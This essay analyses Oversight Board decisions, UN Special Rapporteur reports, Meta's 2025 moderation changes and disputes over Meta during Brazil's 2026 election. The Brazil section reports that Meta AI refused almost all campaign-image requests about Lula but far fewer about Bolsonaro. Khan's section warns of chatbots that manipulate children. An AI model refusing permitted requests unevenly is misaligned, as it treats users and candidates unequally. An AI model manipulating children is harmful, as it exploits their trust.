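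The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying, and both appealed when it stayed up. Meta's systems did not send the video to a human reviewer at either stage. The other person took the case to the Board, which selected it on 21 May 2026. The Board said in *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* that it would consider Meta's policies and human rights responsibilities.

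In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta defended its decision under three policies. Its ban on unwanted manipulated images of people does not protect adult public figures. Meta read the remark as a claim about some refugees, so the rule on hateful conduct did not apply. Its misinformation policy requires a risk of imminent physical harm or interference with political processes for removal, and Meta saw neither. Meta also thought the video did not need an AI label, because it seemed to be meant as comedy.

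On 17 September 2026, in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned that decision and required Meta to remove the video. It went through the same policies:

- Hateful conduct. A majority found that the video accused refugees as a whole of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour, which the policy forbids. A minority thought that the target was the politician's supposed views, and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal.
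- Misinformation. A majority would not have removed the video on this ground but would have given it a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred the milder "AI Info" label. Others would have removed the video, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice.
- Bullying and harassment. The Board agreed with Meta that the councillor, as a public figure, had less protection than a private person.

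The disagreement over labels is about necessity, which requires the least intrusive measure that works. Removal fails that test if a label is enough to stop people being deceived, but labels are not a real alternative if Meta rarely applies them. Earlier in 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) had overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI video about the conflict between Israel and Iran without a "High Risk AI" label.

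The councillor got the fake video taken down because it was hateful to refugees. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake of her saying something equally damaging about taxes would have stayed up with a label. The Board wanted Meta to use that label in more situations and to increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the decision and a companion ruling on a fake video of a young Muslim campaigner produced nine recommendations, and that Meta had 60 days to respond.

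### Whether a platform may ban more than a state

A government would struggle to justify making it a crime to post the councillor video under Article 19. The video contains no call to action, and General Comment No. 34 requires a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat. The Board has nevertheless accepted since 2021 that Meta may remove some hateful posts that a state could not punish.

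The leading case is the Oversight Board's 2021 ruling on Zwarte Piet, a Dutch holiday character traditionally played in blackface. A majority upheld Facebook's removal of a video showing the character. The majority held, in a passage the Board later quoted, that a platform may sometimes act against the "cumulative harms of hate speech" even when a post does not directly incite violence or discrimination. The Board thought that labels and warning screens would not have been enough. In *Knin cartoon* (2022), the Board told Meta to take down a post that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats.

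The Board cites the Special Rapporteur's work as authority. It regularly quotes Kaye's 2019 report to the UN General Assembly on online hate speech, A/74/486, to support the view that companies do not have the obligations of governments, but that their impact requires them to "assess the same kind of questions" about users' freedom of expression. It cites paragraph 28 of his 2018 report, A/HRC/38/35, and paragraphs 47 and 48 of the 2019 report to justify company rules that are stricter than a state's.

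Paragraph 28 is not enough to support the Board's position. Kaye was only predicting there that the "scale and complexity" of online hate might lead companies to restrict more than speech with a clear link to harm, and he still wanted them to justify each restriction.

The 2019 report is better support. Kaye considered a company that bans a derogatory term for a national, racial or religious group, although human rights law would not allow a state to restrict the word on its own. He accepted that a platform's rules may be stricter than a state's, provided the company itself explains, in human rights terms and before it deletes anything, why they depart from the international standard. The passages don't really cover cases where Meta's published rules contain no such explanation and the Board supplies one afterwards. They also don't contain the theory of cumulative harm, which is the Board's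 own.

I think the best argument for the Board's position would be proportionality. Losing a post is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence, so a weaker link to harm might justify removal. But the argument is weakened by the fact that Meta's removals apply worldwide and no judge reviews them.

Oversight Board members have not settled how closely Meta should follow the human rights standard for states. In two later cases about anti-immigration posts, the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave the posts up, but a minority would have allowed removal only for incitement to likely and imminent violence and discrimination, which is close to that standard.

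### The dispute over using human rights law

Susan Benesch, who studies speech that leads to violence, put one objection in the title of a 2020 article, *But Facebook's Not a Country*. States wrote Article 19 to limit their own power, and some of it makes little sense for a company. A platform has no national security of its own to protect, for example. Benesch proposed working out what the law means for companies before asking them to apply it. Aswad made one attempt at this in a 2018 article, where she used the UN Guiding Principles to extend the three-part test to platforms and then tried the test on their rules. Helfer and Land think the Board is well placed to do the same work case by case, and report that other human rights bodies have begun to cite its decisions.

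In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek doubted that the law is definite enough to settle hard cases. People had raised the same worry with Facebook while it was designing the Board. The British case partly supports her, since members who accepted the same standards wanted anything from a mild label to removal. But the test has given steadier results on legality. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, the Board says it found the rule on dangerous organisations too unclear in its first decisions and again in 2025, when Meta's internal criteria for hate symbols turned out to be much broader than the published ones. The law seems to help the Board judge whether a rule is too vague or a penalty arbitrary, but it is much less useful for deciding how much harm justifies a deletion.

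Douek's other concern was that platforms would use the prestige of human rights law while continuing to do what suits them. Helfer and Land accept that this could happen, but reply that critics are comparing the Board with the wrong institution. It looks weak compared with a national court, but international human rights tribunals also depend on the consent of those they judge, receive far more complaints than they can hear and have trouble enforcing their rulings. Many of these tribunals gained authority gradually, and when states first set up such bodies, the realistic alternative was often no review at all.

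The comparison is useful, but the Board is weaker in one respect. Many states negotiate a human rights treaty together, while Meta alone created the Board, and Helfer and Land acknowledge that this makes it easier for Meta to ignore the Board. Money is less of a problem for now, as Meta had committed $280 million by 2022. The European Court of Human Rights had a budget of €74.5 million that year, and it had reviewed over 36,000 applications in 2021, compared with the Board's 20.

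### The Board's record

The Board decides very few cases. Helfer and Land put its early output at 12 to 16 decisions a year. The pace has probably risen, since the British case, which the Board selected in May, was already number 34 for 2026. The Board says that in February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals over removals under its hateful conduct rules alone. The Board often overturns Meta, but it chooses cases that raise doubts about the company's policies, so its reversals don't show how often Meta's moderators make mistakes.

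Its recommendations reach more people. The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the more than 300 it has issued. This is the Board's own figure, and it counts a small change to a notice the same as a major change of policy. Some of the changes were substantial:

- Since 2024 Meta has told users which policy their post allegedly broke, as both Kaye and the Santa Clara Principles had demanded in 2018.
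- Meta stopped treating the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" the Supreme Leader, as a threat during the protests that began in 2022. Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.
- Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other single word. The number of daily posts that contained it and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.
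- From early 2025 Meta let users avoid a penalty for a first, less severe violation by completing a short lesson on the rule. Nearly 3 million people started one within three months.

Even so, the Board says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It had hoped other platforms would submit to independent oversight, perhaps by using the Board, but none has.

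## Khan, her successor and the companies, 2020 to 2026

Irene Khan took office in August 2020, three months after Facebook named the Board's first members. The Board's rules were largely settled, and Khan concentrated on how platforms make money and rank posts, a problem the Board could not address by reviewing single posts. Platforms earn money by holding people's attention, and their ranking systems may spread a false or hateful post because it holds attention well.

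### Khan's early demands

Khan's first thematic report to the Human Rights Council, A/HRC/47/25 of 2021, was about disinformation. She defined it narrowly, as false information that people spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, because Article 19 protects false statements as well as true ones and governments often punish their critics for "fake news". In her 2025 report to the Council, which was about elections, she defined it more broadly, as false or manipulated information that "causes or is intended to cause harm". Someone who passes on a rumour in good faith falls outside the first definition but could fall within the second, so a platform that based its rules on the 2025 text could justify more removals.

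In 2021 Khan asked companies to review their business models and assess whether their algorithms were amplifying falsehoods. She wanted narrow policies on disinformation, applied the same way in every country, and some choice for users over what a platform recommends to them. She also thought governments should regulate platforms, but only to enforce transparency, fair procedures for users and human rights due diligence, not to decide which lawful statements a company must delete.

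Kaye had also recommended transparency laws, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. In the case of the protest post, Kaye's 2018 report would raise the questions of whether the rule on offensive content was clear and whether the deletion was necessary. Khan would also ask why the platform's feed had shown thousands of people a false rumour that the marchers were armed, since the rumour would keep spreading even if the woman won her appeal.

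On 6 December 2021 Khan convened a panel in Geneva on the Board's first year. According to the Albert Hirschman Centre on Democracy's *Debating the Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), she said that Facebook had set up the Board only when it faced intense criticism, government scrutiny and falling public trust. She questioned whether self-regulation was adequate when many of the problems came from the company's business model. She also warned that the Board's rulings might grow into a parallel body of platform law. That would be a side effect of the "case law" Kaye had recommended.

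The panellists disagreed about the Board's prospects. Maina Kiai, one of its members, called it an experiment but was optimistic after its first year. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a member of the critics' group the Real Facebook Oversight Board, objected to the imbalance of power between the company and its overseers and wanted regulation. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office found the Board's decisions and Facebook's responses encouraging. Khan ended by calling for independent outside oversight alongside company schemes like the Board, an idea close to Kaye's proposal for a social media council.

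### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, especially for posts about immigration and gender. Users could now, for example, call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Meta's automated systems would search mainly for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, and the company would generally act on lesser violations only after someone reported them.

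Meta defended the changes as a return to free expression. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. He thought people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they could say on television or in Congress, and that fact-checkers had let their own biases affect what they chose to check. Mark Zuckerberg added that he would work with President Trump against foreign governments pressing American companies to censor more.

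Some of this argument fits Article 19. Kaye had complained about vague rules and wrongful removals, and a company that deletes millions of posts by mistake fails the necessity test. But the responsibility to respect human rights also covers people whom other users threaten or drive off the platform. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Meta should have assessed the likely effects on them before making a major policy change.

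The Board made this objection in April 2025, in a group of decisions on hate speech and other matters. It found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not disclosed whether it had done any human rights due diligence. It called on Meta to identify and address the harm, and in particular to examine whether less automated detection would have worse effects in countries in crisis. But in the same group of decisions, a majority of the Board upheld Meta's choice to leave up two videos that attacked transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports.

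Khan reached a similar conclusion in her final report, presented in June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, she criticised major technology companies for relaxing moderation and cutting back independent fact-checking without adequate human rights due diligence. She and the Board were applying the same passage of the Guiding Principles. The Board had objected more than a year earlier, so it did not borrow the objection from the UN office.

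### Crowd-written notes

In Community Notes, which replaced Meta's US fact-checking, volunteers propose a short correction or missing context for a post. Meta publishes the note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes, whereas it used to show posts to fewer people if fact-checkers had rated them false.

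A note is therefore a milder measure than a fact-check, which counts in its favour under the necessity test, but it must also work. In a deeply polarised country, contributors may not agree on a note until the false post has done its damage, and an organised network could try to manipulate the ratings.

Meta asked the Board where it should be cautious about extending the system beyond the United States, and the Board answered in a policy advisory opinion in 2026. In a statement of 10 September, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) recalled that they saw some benefit in notes for public debate and free expression. They had warned of real-world harm in five settings:

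- repressive states
- places where deep divisions drive political violence
- countries with large disinformation networks
- high-risk elections
- crises and armed conflicts

Meta's plan to test notes in 16 Latin American countries prompted the statement, and the co-chairs said some of those countries certainly had these risks. They approved of testing before a wider launch but asked Meta to analyse each country's risks before moving from a test to full use. The Board was still waiting for the first report on the criteria. The co-chairs also asked Meta to publish data on how notes had performed in the United States, and not to use notes as a reason to end fact-checking, because the two serve different purposes and the writers of notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

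Khan objected to companies making such changes without due diligence. The Board shared the objection but gave Meta a procedure for going ahead. A procedure is more useful than an objection alone to a company that wants to comply, but it also means the Board is helping to manage a policy whose hasty introduction it criticised.

### Khan's final report and AI products

Khan's last report to the Council, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), is dated 11 June 2026. She argued that state and corporate power are converging. A few "tech oligarchs" who own platforms and AI companies now have more influence over the world's information than traditional media owners ever had, and their commercial interests increasingly align with governments' political interests. States are also using security laws, surveillance, internet restrictions and digital identity systems in ways that may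 limit lawful speech, according to the CADE Project's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

This was a harder problem than the one Kaye had described. His hope that human rights law would help companies resist government demands assumed that they wanted to resist. A better argument for refusing is of little use if a company's owners want the same thing as the government.

Khan's remedies therefore depend more on legislation. She called for independent regulators, stronger data protection, and laws requiring companies to carry out human rights due diligence. She also wanted greater interoperability, which lets users of one service communicate with users of another, and data portability, which lets users take their data with them when they leave. Users would have less to fear from a deletion if they could move to another platform without losing their followers. But Khan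 warned that governments can use regulation to censor when the regulator is not independent.

She told the Council that human rights law has no gaps and that the problem is a lack of political will. When she presented the report on 17 June, she also stressed that technology had outpaced existing systems of governance (Dolgoff 2026, *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere*). The two statements are compatible if the problem is enforcement. But the claim that the law has no gaps is too strong for platforms, because the Board's members still disagree about when Meta may delete hateful posts that a state could not punish.

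Khan was concerned about AI services that both generate content and control the platform that distributes it. She wrote that AI summaries in search engines were diverting readers and advertising revenue from news organisations. She also warned about chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children. She opposed blanket social media bans for young people because they could be disproportionate, discriminatory and ineffective. Instead, she wanted governments to make companies build child safety into their products.

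The Board took up part of this subject in 2026 with a consultation on chatbots for teenagers. Its AI rulings that year, including the one on the British councillor, concerned videos that users had posted, which its ordinary procedure can handle. That procedure is harder to apply to a chatbot's private answer to a child, because there is no post for Meta to restore or remove.

### The complaints about Brazil's election

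In October 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in Brazil's presidential election. Flávio Bolsonaro came first in the first round on 4 October, and the runoff was set for 25 October.

Meta was already under criticism in Brazil. LatAm Journalism Review's *Brazilian journalism group reports removals of social media profiles* (2026) reproduced a June statement in which the national journalists' federation accused the company of removing the profiles of independent news sites without explanation. For Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), researchers submitted 15 advertisements containing election disinformation to Facebook, and its checks missed more than half. Amnesty made sure none of them ran.

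Lula's coalition said Meta had disabled its advertising account on 23 September (Ribeiro 2026, *President Lula campaign says Meta blocked its ad account*). On 10 October the campaign publicly accused Meta of election interference (AFP, *Brazil's Lula accuses Meta of election interference*) and complained to the Superior Electoral Court. Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry four days later. The party also alleged that some of Lula's Instagram posts had no sharing button and that some videos played without sound or too fast.

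Meta denied any political motive and blamed "minor technical issues". *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company admitted a one-hour shutdown of advertising and a bug in the count of video views, and said that about 70% of the measures against Lula's accounts had followed court orders. *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* (Gomes, 2026) reported that Meta also said it had fixed the faults and that other faults had affected Bolsonaro.

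The evidence for bias varied in quality. The Workers' Party said that Bolsonaro's videos got 2.6 times as many views as Lula's although he had fewer followers. His videos may simply have been more popular, and faulty view counts are a poor basis for comparison. Dias (2026), in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*, reported that CTRL+Z, a non-profit she co-founded and directs, had gathered more than 1,100 accounts of blocked profiles, lost features and sudden drops in reach, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters. But people chose whether to respond, so the survey cannot show whether Bolsonaro's supporters had less trouble.

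Leaked internal messages were potentially more serious. Folha de S.Paulo reported on 16 October that Meta employees had acknowledged problems with Lula's Instagram profiles while the platform was promoting Bolsonaro's account and WhatsApp channel (EconoTimes, *Meta Faces Brazil Election Bias Claims as Lula Instagram Accounts Face Restrictions*, 2026). Meta replied that the faults were already public and that its staff had only been discussing their severity. A week later, CTRL+Z said that internal files showed faults only on Lula's Instagram, with six high-priority issues still open on 19 October (Morales, *Leaked Meta Files Show Lula Glitches Persist*, 2026). If the files are genuine and complete, they are hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance that it had fixed the problems.

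The best-documented difference concerned Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Brazilians found that it would make campaign images for "Flávio" with his party's ballot number but refused to make them for Lula. It did produce images of Lula for users outside Brazil, which Dias took as a sign that the block was specific to Brazil. Meta later told the court that Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of those relating to Lula.

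These figures show that the product treated the president and the senator unequally, but not why. A safety filter that recognised the president's name but missed the senator's would produce the same pattern as deliberate favouritism.

### The Board and the UN experts respond

The electoral court acted before either the Board or the UN experts. On 15 October Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta not to restrict either candidate's reach without justification and to keep Meta AI neutral. A majority of the court backed the order the next day, according to Kusumoto's *TSE forma maioria para determinar que Meta não interfira em conteúdo* (2026).

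On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. They said it had applied its fraud policies too aggressively to Lula's advertising accounts and should have passed the matter to expert reviewers. In the United States, Meta had wrongly removed the Instagram account of the protest movement No Kings before the midterm elections. The co-chairs asked why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta require human review before it acts against important users.

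The co-chairs' main demand was that Meta develop a way of measuring whether its election work succeeded and publish the results, as the Board had told it to do after Brazil's 2022 election. Four years later, they complained, Meta was still publishing totals of advertisements stored and accounts removed, which do not measure what it had missed or got wrong. They also held the company to its January 2025 promise of more speech and fewer mistakes.

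The UN experts issued their statement the following day. *UN Presses Meta Over Manipulation in Brazil's Election* (Chade, 2026) lists nine signatories. One was Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, whom the Human Rights Council had appointed in July to succeed Khan. Three others were the Special Rapporteurs on judges and lawyers, on assembly and association, and on human rights defenders. The remaining five made up the UN's working group on business and human rights.

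Maldonado and the other experts went further than the co-chairs, who had treated the advertising problem as a mistake. According to the text in the Global Institute for Media and Human Rights' *META must protect political expression and guarantee effective remedy during Brazil elections*, they cited information, some of it from Meta employees, suggesting that the company had disproportionately restricted accounts on one side, though they did not present this as proven. They urged Meta to assess whether its moderation, recommendation and AI systems had done this, to explain and remedy any restrictions, and to deal with complaints before the election ended. They also asked judges to be especially careful about restricting political speech on platforms.

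The experts, unlike the co-chairs, mentioned the difference in AI images. When a request for an image is refused, the Board has no post to review, so the UN office could address a part of the dispute outside the Board's usual work. But it had no more power than the Board to get an answer. Morales (2026) noted in *UN Experts Question Meta on Brazil Vote* that Meta again denied favouring anyone.

The court issued its order five days before the first of these statements, so neither body's statement could have prompted it. The co-chairs' statement was not a ruling, and a case under the Board's ordinary 90-day procedure would have ended long after the vote.

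### The court's fine

Lula won the runoff with 51.79% of the valid votes, according to Lazzeri (2026) in *Digital Sovereignty at Stake*. His victory does not show whether Meta's systems reduced his vote. Two days later, Melo (2026) reported in *Parlamentares dos EUA cobram Meta por tratamento desigual a Lula* that US Senator Bernie Sanders and 12 members of the House of Representatives had put questions to Meta.

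On 10 November the electoral court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for failing to comply properly with the court's 17 orders. Vargas (2026), in *Brazil Court Fines Meta US$1.3 Million*, estimated the fine at about US$1.3 million. It covered three days at 500,000 reais a day and six at 1 million. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, explained that Meta had answered late and incompletely, set its own deadlines in place of the court's, and submitted some reports in English. Bellizze acknowledged that Meta had taken steps to reduce the gap in AI images but found that it had not shown that it treated the candidates identically.

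The judge also wrote that the court (TSE) could not say Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election, because that would require robust proof of intent in a different type of proceeding. The opinion, *REPRESENTAÇÃO Nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, describes the case as a summary procedure with no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence. Meta's lawyers argued that there was no proof of unequal treatment, and that outside studies had ignored repeat viewings and differences between the campaigns' online strategies.

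The court kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret, so outside researchers cannot use them to check the company's account. Bahia Notícias' *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* reports that the court will continue to investigate whether Meta favoured a candidate, with no date for a final judgment.
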